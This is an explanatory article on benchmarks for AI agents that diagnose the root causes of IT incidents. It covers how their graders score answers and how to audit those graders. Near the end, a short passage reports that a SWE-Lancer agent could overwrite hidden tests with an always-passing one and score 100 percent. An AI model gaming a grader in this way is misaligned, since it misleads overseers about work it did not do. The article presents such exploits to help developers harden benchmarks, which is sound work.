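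A diagnosis can also be correct at more than one point in the chain of causes. For the failed inventory calls, an engineer might name the inventory service, the setting that links its address to a program, or whoever changed that setting. According to an article on Hugging Face, some models in ITBench-AA, another diagnosis benchmark, also named the tool that had injected the fault, and in a literal sense they were right.

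Faults that affect a whole server cause similar trouble, because every program on that server slows down. When a server was at fault, the agents that Bi and colleagues tested mentioned it in 85 to 90 percent of runs but mostly blamed a program or service running on it. This is a mistake, because restarting that program would leave the server broken, but it is much less serious than blaming an unrelated part of the system.

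### OpenRCA and its scores since 2025

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is an early benchmark of this kind for language models. Xu and colleagues started with 1,753 failure records from an annual competition in automated operations, covering a telecom database, a bank and an online market, and reduced the larger sets to leave 412 records. Three engineers then checked whether the telemetry pointed to the labelled cause, which left 335 failures and more than 68 GB of telemetry. Xu and colleagues present these as real-world failures, but later papers that use the data describe the faults as injected.

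Each question gives a half-hour window and asks for one or more of the faulty component, the time the fault began, and the reason for it. An answer counts only if every requested part is right. The best result in the original paper was 11.34 percent, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet running in RCA-agent, a program that lets the model analyse the telemetry with Python.

The public leaderboard, Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), lists only results from January 2025, so later scores have to come from separate papers. The main ones are Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *EviRCA*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *From General Agents to RCA Experts*, and Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*

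| Reported by | Method and model | Cases | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | RCA-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | All 335 | 11.3% |
| Gopal and Krishnan, citing its developers | RCAFlow, DeepSeek-V3 | All 335 | 38.8% |
| Wang, Qin and colleagues | EviRCA, DeepSeek V4 Pro | All 335 | 43.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | Codex, GPT-5.5 | Latest 20% | 44.9% |
| Huang and colleagues | OpsHarness, GPT-5.5, after learning from earlier cases | Latest 20% | 58.0% |

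The last two figures are averages over the three systems, based on about 70 cases, only 11 of them from the telecom system. *DataTrace* (November 2026) still described strong models as solving well under half of OpenRCA. The results in the table are consistent with this, except for those of the agent that had already studied the same systems.

Knowing the system makes a large difference. RCAFlow receives a file of rules for handling faults, and without it, its score falls to about 12 percent with the same model. Huang and colleagues describe a telecom incident in which an agent blamed a server because its count of network errors had jumped. An engineer who had worked with the system would have known to ignore that counter, which is always erratic under load. The real cause was a container (a packaged program) whose processor use had risen from near zero, an increase that looked modest next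 to the jump in network errors.

A single average also hides how much the systems differ. EviRCA solved 62.7 percent of the telecom cases but only 29.7 percent of the online market cases. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) warn that engineers often treat the best pooled score as a recommendation for their own system.

The table has no scores from the strongest models of late 2026. Bi and colleagues tested somewhat newer models than those in the table, and the best, GPT-6.1 Sol running in Codex, ranked the right component first in 88.9 percent of 90 cases. This task is much easier than OpenRCA's because the model didn't have to give the reason for the fault or the time it occurred. Only 14 of the 90 cases came from OpenRCA.

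### Datasets that simple rules could solve

Before building their own benchmark, Fang and colleagues tested how hard the existing ones were. They wrote a deliberately crude program, SimpleRCA, which raises an alert when a metric leaves its normal range, when a service becomes several times slower than usual, or when its log contains many words such as "ERROR". It then names the service with the most alerts as the source of the fault.

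On one set of faults in Sock Shop, a small demonstration store, SimpleRCA named the right service first in 83 percent of cases, while BARO, a published statistical method, never did. On a set from another demonstration shop, SimpleRCA scored 91 percent, against 93 for the specialised method Nezha. But another method, Eadro, was clearly ahead of SimpleRCA on Eadro's own TrainTicket data, with 99 percent against 81. On a second Sock Shop set, both SimpleRCA and BARO did poorly, though SimpleRCA was still ahead with 24 percent.

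Fang and colleagues found that in most of the older cases the broken service also showed the strongest symptoms, so there was little need to work out how the fault had spread. The systems were also simpler than they looked. In two datasets with 69 services each, all the requests together reached only 27.

On the 1,430 new cases, 11 specialised methods ranked the right service first 21 percent of the time on average, and the best reached 37 percent. Some took hours instead of the seconds they had previously needed. Others failed because an important service emitted too little telemetry, or because they assumed a steady request rate during an incident. The low scores therefore reflect several difficulties, not just faults that spread further. They also don't measure how a current language model would do on these cases.

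Bi and colleagues tested SimpleRCA and three mid-tier language models on the 90 cases in RCAtlas. SimpleRCA found the right component in 33 percent of cases. The language models averaged 65 percent when they received a summary of the evidence in a single prompt, and 73 percent when they could query the data themselves.

The language model's advantage over a statistical method depends on the type of fault. When a component had run out of a resource such as memory, a statistical method that looks for unusually high metrics scored 62 percent, and GPT-6 Luna with the single prompt scored 65. On errors, outages and configuration faults, where the evidence is mostly in logs and traces, the statistical method scored 15 percent and the agents using Luna scored 67. A benchmark with mostly resource faults would make language models look only slightly better than the statistical method.

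### Vague reports on a live system

On-call engineers often start with less information than these benchmarks provide. Gong, Choi and colleagues tried to reproduce this situation in *ORCA-Bench*. They ran an online shop of 19 microservices for six days, which produced more than 50 GB of telemetry. The agent can read the shop's source code and search the telemetry with the monitoring tools that engineers use.

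The agent starts some of the 1,079 tasks with a report that names the failing service, and others with a report only that users are having problems with the site. The report may arrive minutes or many hours after the fault begins, and faults may overlap. In some tasks nothing is broken, and the agent should conclude that there is no incident.

At medium difficulty, the best of five models found every root cause in 25.3 percent of incidents. On the hardest tasks, which start from vague reports, the best score was 10 percent. Agents often settled on the most visible symptom. The weakest model proposed an implausible cause in roughly 40 percent of investigations. Without the source code, the models' scores fell by 9 to 16 points, so the benchmark partly measures the ability to read code.

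These scores look very different from the 88.9 percent in RCAtlas, but the tasks differ too. Bi and colleagues tell the model when the incident happened and which components to consider, and nearly all their cases have a single cause. An ORCA-Bench agent may have to work out the time, the components and the number of causes itself. The two studies also used different models, so the gap can't be attributed to any one difference.

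Traversal, a company that sells AI tools for diagnosing incidents, developed ORCA-Bench with Columbia University and Cornell Tech. Gong and colleagues argue that models would do even worse in real companies, whose systems are larger and less well documented. They also cite agents' lack of experience with the system at the start of each task, but this makes the benchmark harder than a job where such experience builds up, so it is a reason to expect better results in real companies. Huang and colleagues found that learning from past incidents raised GPT-5.5's score on OpenRCA by 13 points.

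### Answers that a program can check

Some questions about logs have answers that follow from a definition. In *How Do LLMs Reason About Distributed Systems Logs?*, Georgiev, Hydher and colleagues simulated four processes, Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, that exchange messages. Each event in the log carries a vector clock, which is a list with one counter per process. A process adds one to its own counter at every event. When it receives a message, it also raises any counter in its list that is lower than the sender's to match.

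Suppose Alice sends a message at [2,0,0,0] and Bob receives it at [2,2,0,0]. None of Alice's numbers is higher than the matching number in Bob's list, and one is lower, so her event came before his. If Dave saves his state at [0,0,0,3], his list is higher than Alice's in one place and lower in another. His event and Alice's are concurrent, meaning neither could have influenced the other.

The researchers asked models to count the pairs of concurrent events in a log, to find the latest consistent state of the four processes, and to find the latest set of saved states from which the system could safely restart. The logs had between 100 and 50,000 events, and even 100 events make 4,950 pairs to compare. GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.7 together got all but eight of 234 answers right, each time by writing a short script to compute the result. DeepSeek, which couldn't run code, got none of the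 26 counts right.

These grades are beyond reasonable dispute, but the tasks test whether a model can turn a definition into a program, not whether it can decide which of several suspicious signs matters. Georgiev and colleagues also gave the models 16 short logs from a simulated network of small wireless devices, 14 with a routing fault and two without. The same three models fully diagnosed only five to eight. All five hosted models failed both cases in which two devices kept sending traffic to each other. Four of them identified the fault and the devices but misjudged when it started by more than 15 seconds, probably because the fault's main sign is the absence of normal activity.

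In TraceRoot, which Dhatri C and Yashwanth introduced in *Executable Ground Truth*, the agent reads the logs, edits the faulty source file, and submits the repair. A program then tries to reproduce the original failure from end to end. The agent doesn't have to describe the cause in words that a grader recognises, and any repair that works can pass.

Three reasoning models repaired all five incidents, and three models without reasoning repaired only one each, mostly because they never finished. Five incidents are too few to rank good models, because a model that could repair only 55 percent of such faults would still have a 5 percent chance of fixing all five. The check also covers only the scenario it replays, so a patch that suppresses the symptom might pass. This method suits faults in source code better than problems such as a full disk or a failing server.

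### Whether the telemetry identifies the cause

Developers who know which fault they injected may still set an unsolvable problem. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* gives three examples from OpenRCA's banking system. In one, the labelled cause is high memory use on a database server from 14:57, but memory use was about 98 percent before, during and after that time. In another, 13 components behaved abnormally, and the labelled one had fewer anomalies than many of the others. In the third, two components showed nearly identical patterns, but the answer key names only one of them.

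The first example is the most convincing. Unless some other signal marks the change, nobody could tell from this telemetry when the fault began. The other two are less clear, because a cause that produces weaker signals than its symptoms may be hard to find but not impossible. Fang and colleagues criticised older datasets for the opposite problem, that the service with the strongest signals was usually the cause. Traversal also chose its examples from 136 banking cases and sells a competing product.

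Xu and colleagues had tried to exclude such cases, and their engineers removed 77 of the 412 records. But if the engineers already knew the labelled cause, they could have found the evidence for it persuasive even if they couldn't have identified the cause unaided. In Gopal and Krishnan's audit, an AI agent that also knew the answers looked for supporting evidence in 70 cases from the online market. The labelled component had at least one abnormal metric in 69 of them, but Gopal and Krishnan acknowledge that this doesn't show that someone without the answer could have singled it out.

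When Wang, Qin and colleagues ran EviRCA with two models, both models failed 81 to 87 percent of the cases that either one failed. They conclude from this overlap that the evidence itself is often ambiguous. However, both models worked from the same automatically extracted summary, which omitted the faulty component in more than a fifth of the failures that involved a single fault. The models may therefore have failed the same cases because the summary left out evidence they needed.

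An experiment by Gopal and Krishnan suggests that many failures occur because the model doesn't know how the system behaves. They kept the extracted evidence fixed and gave GPT-5.2 a set of rules drawn from incidents in a second installation of the same online market. The model then solved 28 of 78 cases, up from 11. For most of the additional cases, the evidence was probably sufficient for someone who knew the system.

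Bi and colleagues give the best indication of how common unsolvable cases are. They screened 542 cases from the eight public datasets, mostly with automatic checks and a language model as reviewer, and found only 348 valid. In 56 cases, about a tenth, they found no evidence of the fault in the telemetry. The most common problem, found in 69 cases, was that the supposedly normal period before the fault wasn't clean. Even among the 90 cases they used, they found three that fail because of the data, including one in which the fault left almost no trace.

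A stronger test would be to give the telemetry to several engineers who haven't seen the answer and keep only the cases on which they agree. That would make the grading fairer but the work less realistic. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes telemetry from large datacentre networks as noisy, partial and asynchronous, so engineers sometimes can't identify a cause either. A benchmark could keep some of these cases if it accepted "the evidence is insufficient" as the right answer.

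### Injected faults and real incidents

Benchmarks can also reward habits that would be bad practice elsewhere. Engineers often suspect the component that misbehaved first, since causes come before effects. When Gopal and Krishnan deleted an instruction to do this from their agent, the share of cases it solved in one installation of the online market rose from 14 to 24 percent. They suspect that OpenRCA's faults follow one another so closely that the first abnormal readings in a window are often left over from the previous fault. They haven't tested that explanation, but if it is right, the benchmark penalises sound reasoning because its faults are too close together.

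OpenRCA also omits the record of recent deployments and configuration changes, which, as Traversal points out, is often enough to identify the cause of a real incident. An engineer who sees that a service failed two minutes after an update has good reason to check that update first.

In real incidents, engineers can also test a diagnosis by acting on it. Huang and colleagues describe an incident at a large cloud company in which an engineer saw the number of active database sessions drop from 391 to 52 and blamed the database. Fixing it didn't help. Further investigation showed that a container's processor use had risen from 1.6 to 98 percent, and restarting the container restored the service. An agent working from recorded telemetry would have failed on that first answer, but the engineer learned from the mistake and solved the next such incident quickly.

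Even a perfect diagnosis benchmark would measure a different skill from writing the tracing code. General ability also predicts diagnostic skill only imperfectly. In Bi and colleagues' study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro had almost the same score on a broad index of AI capability. With Codex, however, DeepSeek found the faulty component in 86 percent of cases and MiMo in 74 percent. Part of the gap arose because MiMo left some cases unfinished.

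## How to score a diagnosis

A diagnosis benchmark doesn't check function names or span counts, but the grader still compares the model's answer with a key. If the answer has to match one particular description of the fault exactly, a model can find the fault and still fail because it described the fault differently.

Even a single component can have several correct names. Many of these benchmarks use Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of servers and puts each copy of a service in a unit called a pod. An engineer may name one pod of the cart service as the cause of an incident, while the answer key contains only "cart". RCAtlas, by Bi and colleagues, prevents this mismatch by converting each answer to the key's level of detail before comparing them. The conversion only goes from specific to general, so "cart" still fails if the key names one particular pod, which is fair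 if the other pods are healthy.

Disagreements over the type of fault are harder to avoid. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) counts a diagnosis as correct only if both the faulty component and the type of fault match the key. The model chooses from a list of labels, but some of the 57 fault types are very similar, such as a health check that uses the wrong port and one that uses the wrong protocol. On a demonstration shop with 11 services, GPT-5 named the right component in 86 percent of cases, the right fault type in 69 percent, and both in 68 percent.

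In about 18 percent of cases, GPT-5 correctly located the fault but did not correctly identify it. Under the strict score, these answers count the same as ones that blame an unrelated service, although they would at least start an engineer in the right place. Wang and colleagues also publish separate scores for locating the fault and identifying it, which show the difference.

### Six rules and two answers

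An incident can have several causes, and a model can blame several components. Let k be the number of causes in the answer key, n the number of components the model names, and h the number of those components that are in the key. Precision is the share of named components that are right, h/n, and recall is the share of true causes that the model found, h/k. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2h/(n + k).

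The table applies six rules to two answers. In the first incident, A is the only cause, but the model also names two other components, X and Y. In the second, the causes are A and B, but the model names only A.

| Rule | Score | Cause A; answer A, X, Y | Causes A, B; answer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact set | 1 if h = k = n, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At least one hit | 1 if h ≥ 1, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |
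| Precision | h/n | 0.33 | 1 |
| Recall | h/k | 1 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 2h/(n + k) | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Precision at full recall | h/n if h = k, otherwise 0 | 0.33 | 0 |

The short answer scores higher on F1, but the long one scores higher on precision at full recall. Both get zero under the exact-set rule and full marks under the at-least-one-hit rule.

Which answer is better depends on how it will be used. An engineer with the long answer checks three components and ends the outage. An engineer with the short answer repairs A, finds the site still broken, and has no other lead. But if a program restarts every listed component without human approval, the long answer might take down a healthy database.

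The rule also affects how cautious a model should be. Suppose a model is certain about A and thinks there is a probability q that B is also a cause. Under precision at full recall, naming only A scores 1 − q on average, and naming both scores q + (1 − q)/2, so naming B is worthwhile if q is more than one third. Under the exact-set rule or F1, q has to be more than one half. Under the at-least-one-hit rule, extra names never lower the score, so a model could get full marks by naming every part of the system. The prompt should state the rule, because otherwise two equally good models can get different scores by guessing differently about how sure they need to be.

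Ranked answers avoid part of this problem. In RCAtlas, models can rank up to five suspects. Bi and colleagues' main measure counts only the first, but a second measure gives half credit if a single cause is ranked second and one-third credit if it is ranked third. When an incident has two causes, the model can list them in either order.

Bi and colleagues reject the common top-k measure, which counts a case as solved if the cause appears anywhere in the first k answers. Some of the methods they compared always give one answer and others give about 14, so the measure would favour the longer lists. Random guessing can also score well on it. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) asked models for three hypotheses per incident. One of the test systems had five types of fault, so three different random guesses would include the right type 60 percent of the time.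 The hypotheses from Llama 3.2, a small model, included it 64 percent of the time.

### ITBench-AA and the penalty for extra names

ITBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis and IBM launched in May 2026, scores diagnoses by precision at full recall. Its 59 incidents are stored snapshots of Kubernetes systems, with alerts, logs, metrics, traces and a map of the components. Each model tries every incident three times. Results can differ widely between runs. In Bi and colleagues' study, three runs of GPT-6 Luna in Codex on the same 90 cases scored 62, 69 and 76 percent.

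In one ITBench-AA incident, customers can't use an online shop because a network policy, a rule about which traffic to allow, blocks the front end. A model that names only the policy scores 1. If it also names the front end, which merely shows the symptoms, it scores 0.5. If it names only the front end, it scores 0.

Claude Opus 4.7 led at launch with 47 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46 and Qwen3.7 Max with 42, according to the article on Hugging Face. On the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*, GPT-5.6 Sol leads with 56.2 percent, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5. The 0.6-point gap between the top two equals about one perfect answer in 177 attempts.

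Opus 4.7's score of 47 percent means that it found every cause in at least 47 percent of its attempts, since no attempt can earn more than 1. It could have done so in as many as 94 percent if it added one wrong name for each right one. A model that often misses the cause can have the same average as one that finds it but also names wrong ones. Publishing recall next to the score would distinguish them.

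ITBench-AA penalises extra names, including the controller of Chaos Mesh, the tool that injected some of the faults. A model that names both the right component and the controller loses half its mark, and one that names only the controller scores zero.

The model is right in more than a literal sense. An engineer who found such a tool running during an outage would want to report it. ITBench-AA also requires the minimal set of independent root causes, which could be the controller alone, since the other component's fault depends on it.

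Taking off half the mark when a model names the injection tool's controller makes the score depend on a dispute about the word "cause" as well as on diagnostic skill. The argument for the penalty is that the test cluster stands in for a company's system, which would usually have no such tool, so naming the controller doesn't help diagnose a real outage. That is a reason to keep the tool out of the evidence, as Bi and colleagues do. If that isn't practical, the prompt could say that the tool doesn't count as a cause, or the grader could remove it from the answer before calculating precision.

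Penalising ordinary wrong suspects is easier to defend, because someone has to investigate each one. In an incident with one cause and 30 components, a list of all 30 would earn full marks under the at-least-one-hit rule but only 3 percent under ITBench-AA's. But ITBench-AA's rule is harsh on the first extra name, which halves the mark even if the true cause is at the top of the list and the engineer can rule out the other suspect in a few minutes. If answers were ranked, the grader could treat that model more leniently than one that put the wrong suspect first.

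The Hugging Face article suggests that models that investigate for too long collect extra names. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 turns per incident and scored 30 percent, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 turns and scored 46 percent. But a model may also take many turns because it is lost, and would then miss the cause. The combined score can't show which happened. Short investigations don't guarantee a high score. GPT-6 Astra now takes the fewest turns on the leaderboard, 12.9 on average, but is not among the top three.

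### OpenRCA 2.0: the right service in the wrong set

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, show how much the choice of rule can matter. They tested 11 models on 500 incidents and reported three averages:

| What counts as success | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The answer contains at least one true root-cause service | 76.0% |
| The agent also ties that service to the symptom by a verified causal path | 61.5% |
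| The answer contains exactly the true set of root causes | 20.7% |

To check the path, the benchmark needs a record of how each fault spread. Fang and colleagues know which service they broke, so they build this record from cause to effect, verifying each step from that service to the symptom that users notice. In the earlier case of the unreachable inventory service, this would mean starting with the broken address, confirming that the cart's calls to it began to fail, and then confirming that the cart's errors reached the front page. Someone who worked backwards from the front page might stop at the cart, which is the mistake that the agent mABC made.

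According to the dataset's description, *OpenRCA2 v1 (500 cases, 2026-05-02 snapshot)* (2026), the cases come from a ticket-booking site, a hotel-booking site and an online shop. The longest path passes through three services in the median case and nine at most. One hotel case has two root causes, the services `geo` and `profile`, so an answer of `geo` alone would count as a hit but fail the exact-set rule.

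The developers discarded incidents whose causal graph contained a loop. Real outages can have loops, for example when a slow service makes its callers retry, and the retries slow it further. The results therefore apply to incidents where damage spreads in one direction.

On average, the agents named at least one part of the system that was really at fault in 76.0 percent of cases, but this measure is generous because it ignores wrong names and missing causes. They gave a complete and correct list, one an engineer could rely on, in only 20.7 percent. In the difference between the two, 55.3 percent of cases, the agents named a true cause but got the full set wrong. The three averages don't show whether these lists were mostly too long or too short, which matters to anyone trying to improve the agents.

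In 61.5 percent of cases, the agent named a true cause and also explained how the fault reached the user. In another 14.5 percent, it named a true cause without a verified path, which Fang and colleagues call an ungrounded diagnosis. That is about one in five of the cases where it named a true cause. Some of these may be lucky guesses, but the agent may also have had a sound reason and left a step out of its explanation.

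Coding agents can also reach a correct patch through a poor process. *DataTrace*, a benchmark that scores the evidence behind an answer, cites the AgentLens study, in which some passing runs relied on chaotic or unverified steps. The share of such runs ranged from 0.5 to 23.2 percent of passing runs, depending on the model, and the models ranked differently by process quality than by pass rate.

### Giving credit for evidence

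*Cloud-OpsBench* grades what an agent looked at as well as what it concluded. Wang and colleagues captured 754 incidents on two demonstration systems and stored the replies to 12 kinds of diagnostic query. Each agent chooses its queries, but agents that send the same query about the same incident get the same reply. The grader can then check which facts each agent saw without relying on the agent's account of its reasoning.

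For each incident, the researchers list the facts that a complete investigation should establish, which they call milestones. In one case, the shop's currency service receives no traffic. Kubernetes forwards requests only to pods whose labels match a rule called a selector, and this selector requires the label `env=production`, which the pods lack. There are four milestones:

- M1: the service has no pods to send requests to.
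- M2: the selector requires `env=production`.
- M3: the pods don't have that label.
- M4: the application's configuration file shows both the selector and the labels.

The evidence is complete if the agent establishes M1 and either M4 or both M2 and M3. For partial credit, the grader averages the scores for facts that are required together and takes the highest score among alternatives. An agent that establishes only M1 and M2 therefore scores [1 + max(0, ½)]/2, or 0.75. It may give the right diagnosis without having checked the pods' labels.

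The researchers tested 11 models in the same basic agent program. Combining their figures for the 11-service shop gives four outcomes for two of the models:

| | GPT-5 | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis, complete evidence | 35% | 33% |
| Correct diagnosis, incomplete evidence | 33% | 9% |
| Wrong diagnosis, complete evidence | 4% | 22% |
| Wrong diagnosis, incomplete evidence | 28% | 36% |

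GPT-5 gave the correct final answer in 68 percent of cases, and Qwen3-14B in 42 percent. If a benchmark also required complete evidence, they would score almost the same. That would understate GPT-5's skill, since it often needed less evidence to reach the right answer. Qwen3-14B often had every necessary fact and still drew the wrong conclusion, so checking for complete evidence can't replace checking the diagnosis.

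The missing evidence also varies in importance. In one incident, an agent saw that the shipping service had no pods and that its selector was `shipping_service`. It correctly reported a mismatch without checking that the pods' label was `shippingservice`. The check would have been quick, but the conclusion was already very likely. In another, an agent saw a service's response time rise from about 2 milliseconds to about 4,000 and correctly blamed an artificial delay in the code. It never opened the code, so a developer would still have had to find the line that makes the program sleep for three seconds.

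A correct but unsupported diagnosis can save time for an engineer who is going to check it anyway. The lack of support is more serious when the agent makes the repair itself, because nobody else will notice that the diagnosis was a guess until the repair fails.

Evidence scores depend heavily on the program that runs the model. On a 41-service ticket-booking site, 38 percent of GLM-5.1's investigations had complete evidence when it ran in a basic agent program, compared with 81 percent when it ran in Codex. The share of correct diagnoses was also higher in Codex, at 67 percent compared with 55. On the smaller shop, two other programs each had 84 percent of diagnoses right, but one had complete evidence in 68 percent of cases and the other in 81 percent. A low evidence score may therefore mean that the program let the model stop early.

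### Judging the reasoning itself

The replies an agent receives show what it saw but not how it interpreted them. Riddell and colleagues tried to grade the reasoning directly. They ran six open-weight models through a total of 48,000 simulated failure scenarios, which took 228 days of computing time. The scenarios cover only 300 distinct faults, each repeated with different models, ways of organising the work, and forms of input. They gave the models ready-made alerts and descriptions of the system instead of raw telemetry, so that poor data handling wouldn't hide how well the models reasoned.

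The models did poorly even in this simplified setting. On the harder of the two test systems, the best result for naming both the right component and fault type within three hypotheses was about 9 percent. The models were older and mostly much weaker than those on the current ITBench-AA leaderboard, so the study is more useful for its method than for its scores.

The researchers compiled a list of 16 reasoning failures, such as inventing evidence or blaming the component that reports a symptom, and used GPT-5 to search 3,073 runs for them. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 30 runs and reported very high agreement (a kappa of 0.92). But a sample that small can contain few or no examples of the rarer failures, so the check doesn't show that GPT-5 recognises all 16 equally well.

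Four failures were most clearly associated with wrong diagnoses: settling on one suspect too early, repeating steps without progress, choosing evidence arbitrarily, and keeping a belief that later evidence contradicts. A correct diagnosis was at least 45 percent less likely when one of these was present. The failures may not have caused the wrong diagnoses, because a confusing incident could produce both.

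Two other failures, relying on weak evidence and blaming the component that shows the symptom, were more common in runs with correct answers. Riddell and colleagues attribute this odd result to their scoring. Every model had to give three hypotheses, even if it would otherwise have given only one. A run counted as correct if any of the three was right, and as flawed if any had a flaw. A model could therefore give a sound first answer, add two weak ones to fill the list, and appear to have succeeded because of bad reasoning. Scoring each hypothesis separately would fix this.

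Their measure of causal paths has a different weakness because it checks only that a path exists on the map of the system, not that the fault followed it. In one comparison, Llama 3.3 gave at least one valid path in 73 percent of runs and Qwen3 4B in 2 percent. Yet they found the right component and fault type almost equally often, in 31 and 29 percent of runs. Qwen3 4B rarely used its tools to explore the map, so it often made up the route. A path that is only possible is much weaker evidence than the verified paths in *OpenRCA 2.0*.

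### Whether other routes still earn credit

Grading the steps of an investigation could repeat the original mistake of penalising sound work for differing from what the benchmark's developers expected. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues don't require any particular sequence of commands, and extra queries don't lower the evidence score. They also searched all the stored replies for every one that reveals a required fact, and found an average of about three ways to establish each milestone. Two people with experience of running Kubernetes then reviewed every list of milestones, and a third settled disagreements. The review led to changes in 9.4 percent of the lists.

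They also audited 100 correct diagnoses that the grader had marked as having incomplete evidence. In 73, the agent had stopped at a revealing log message or event without tracing it to its source. In 22, it had guessed from evidence that fitted more than one explanation. Only five had established the cause by a valid route missing from the benchmark's list. Crediting such routes would raise the overall share of complete investigations by less than two percentage points.

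This is good evidence that few valid routes are missing, but that conclusion depends on what counts as valid. Wang and colleagues require the agent to inspect the faulty setting or component directly. An engineer might reasonably consider one explicit error message enough to begin the repair, and some of the 73 investigations might pass by that standard. The requirement is fair for a benchmark that measures complete investigations, provided the prompt asks for a complete investigation. If it doesn't, a model that stops once it has identified the fault loses marks for an unstated requirement.

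Leaving one service out of a causal path can lower an agent's score for links much more than its score for services. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) compares agents' accounts with hand-annotated paths and finds a gap between F1 for the services on a path and F1 for the links between them. Part of such a gap comes from how F1 is calculated. Suppose a fault spreads from a database to orders, then to checkout, and then to the front page, and an agent leaves out orders. The agent has named three of the four services and no wrong ones, so its F1 for services is 0.86. But it has also replaced two true links with a false one, from the database straight to checkout. It gives two links, only one of which is among the three correct ones, so its F1 for links is 0.40. An engineer might not mind the omission if the repair is in the database.

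The order of an investigation is the hardest part of the route to grade fairly. *Cloud-OpsBench* has an order score that withholds credit for a fact if the agent finds it before the facts that should lead to it, unless the agent looks it up again later. In the currency-service case, an engineer who suspects a recent configuration change might check the selector and the labels first, then confirm that the service has no pods. They would establish every required fact but get only 0.5 for order. A strange order may come from random searching or from a good hunch. Wang and colleagues report the order score separately, so it doesn't affect whether the evidence counts as complete.

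## How to check a grader before trusting its scores

The developers of *Cloud-OpsBench* could estimate how often their evidence rule missed a valid route because they had audited 100 of its verdicts. Developers can check any grader in a similar way, by giving it work whose quality they already know. The first three checks look slightly different for each kind of grader:

| Check | Hidden tests | Rubric | Answer key for a diagnosis |
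|---|---|---|---|
| Trace every demand to a source | A sentence of the prompt, or a convention visible in the repository | The same, for each criterion | The telemetry that the model receives |
| Grade correct work | Solutions by programmers who haven't seen the reference solution | The same solutions, in varied styles | The right cause in other words, or at another level of detail |
| Grade broken work | An empty patch, and patches with realistic bugs | Polished code that crashes | A symptom, or a list of every component |

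The other two checks are the same for all graders. Someone reads a sample of the failures, and competent people attempt the task using the same prompt as the models.

Many of these steps appear in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents the checklist, which is based on a study of 17 benchmarks and on earlier reports of faults. Its three parts cover whether a task can be solved only by an agent with the intended skill, whether a pass means success, and whether the developers report their benchmark's limits. Zhu and colleagues applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in the tasks, seven had faults in the grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

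### Tracing every assertion

One assertion can check several requirements. The one in the slow-request test checks the function's name, the report's layout and the choice of requests, but only the last follows from the prompt. For each of the other two, the developer can either state it in the prompt or stop testing for it.

Comparing the prompt, the reference solution and the grader also exposes contradictions. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two faulty tasks from ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data-analysis tasks. In one, the prompt requires a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the grading script searches the list for drug names such as "Foscarnet". In the other, the prompt names one data file and the reference solution reads a different one. Several rounds of human review had missed both faults, which the benchmark's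 authors later confirmed.

### Correct work that should pass

The reference solution should go through the grader first, because even a reference solution can fail. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) excluded two tasks, both from well-known collections of small Python exercises, because their reference solutions failed the hidden tests in the study's setup.

A grader that passes the reference solution may still reject other correct solutions, so the developers also need correct work by people who haven't seen the reference. They can best get it by having a few engineers attempt the task with the same prompt, tools and time limit as the models. The engineers should write down every question they would have asked a client, because each question may point to a gap in the prompt. If the grader rejects one of their solutions, a reviewer who hasn't seen the tests can decide whether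 the solution meets the prompt's requirements.

Testing a grader on a handful of correct solutions can reveal a fault but can't prove that the grader is fair. If it accepts five out of five, it could still reject as many as 45 percent of correct solutions to that task, since a grader with that rejection rate would accept all five about one time in 20. Pooling the results of many tasks gives a much better estimate for the benchmark as a whole, though any single task may still be graded unfairly.

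### Broken work that should fail

The easiest broken submission to make is an empty one. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing would score 38 percent on the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. That is more than an agent built on GPT-4o scored. Some customers in these tasks ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. In those cases the grader only checks that the booking stays the same, so an agent passes even if it never reads the request.

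Developers should also try to cheat their own grader. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files inside without knowing the password. It could replace them with a test that always passes and score 100 percent without doing any of the jobs.

Realistic bugs are harder to produce, because a useful one has to go undetected by ordinary tests. He, Choi and colleagues (*HARDTESTGEN*, 2025) had a language model propose flawed solutions to programming-contest problems, then write inputs that would make them fail. One problem asks for the total distance from every point in a tree-shaped network to its root. A slow program that retraces each path is fast enough on random trees, which are shallow, but runs out of time on a tree that is one long chain.

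He and colleagues measured the precision and recall of the resulting tests, called HardTests. Precision is the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct programs that the tests accept, or 1 − r. The researchers took the true verdicts from the contests' official tests or online judges. On programs by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, adding the inputs aimed at flawed solutions raised precision from 64.7 to 79.2 percent, while recall fell only from 92.0 to 91.7 percent. The much stricter tests therefore rejected almost no additional correct programs. That is easier to achieve in contests, where the problem statement specifies the correct output, than in engineering tasks that leave many choices open.

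Precision also depends on whose programs the tests grade. The same HardTests had a precision of 93.2 percent on programs by GPT-4o. A weaker model submits more wrong programs, so more of them pass. Developers who quote the precision of their tests should therefore name the models they measured it on.

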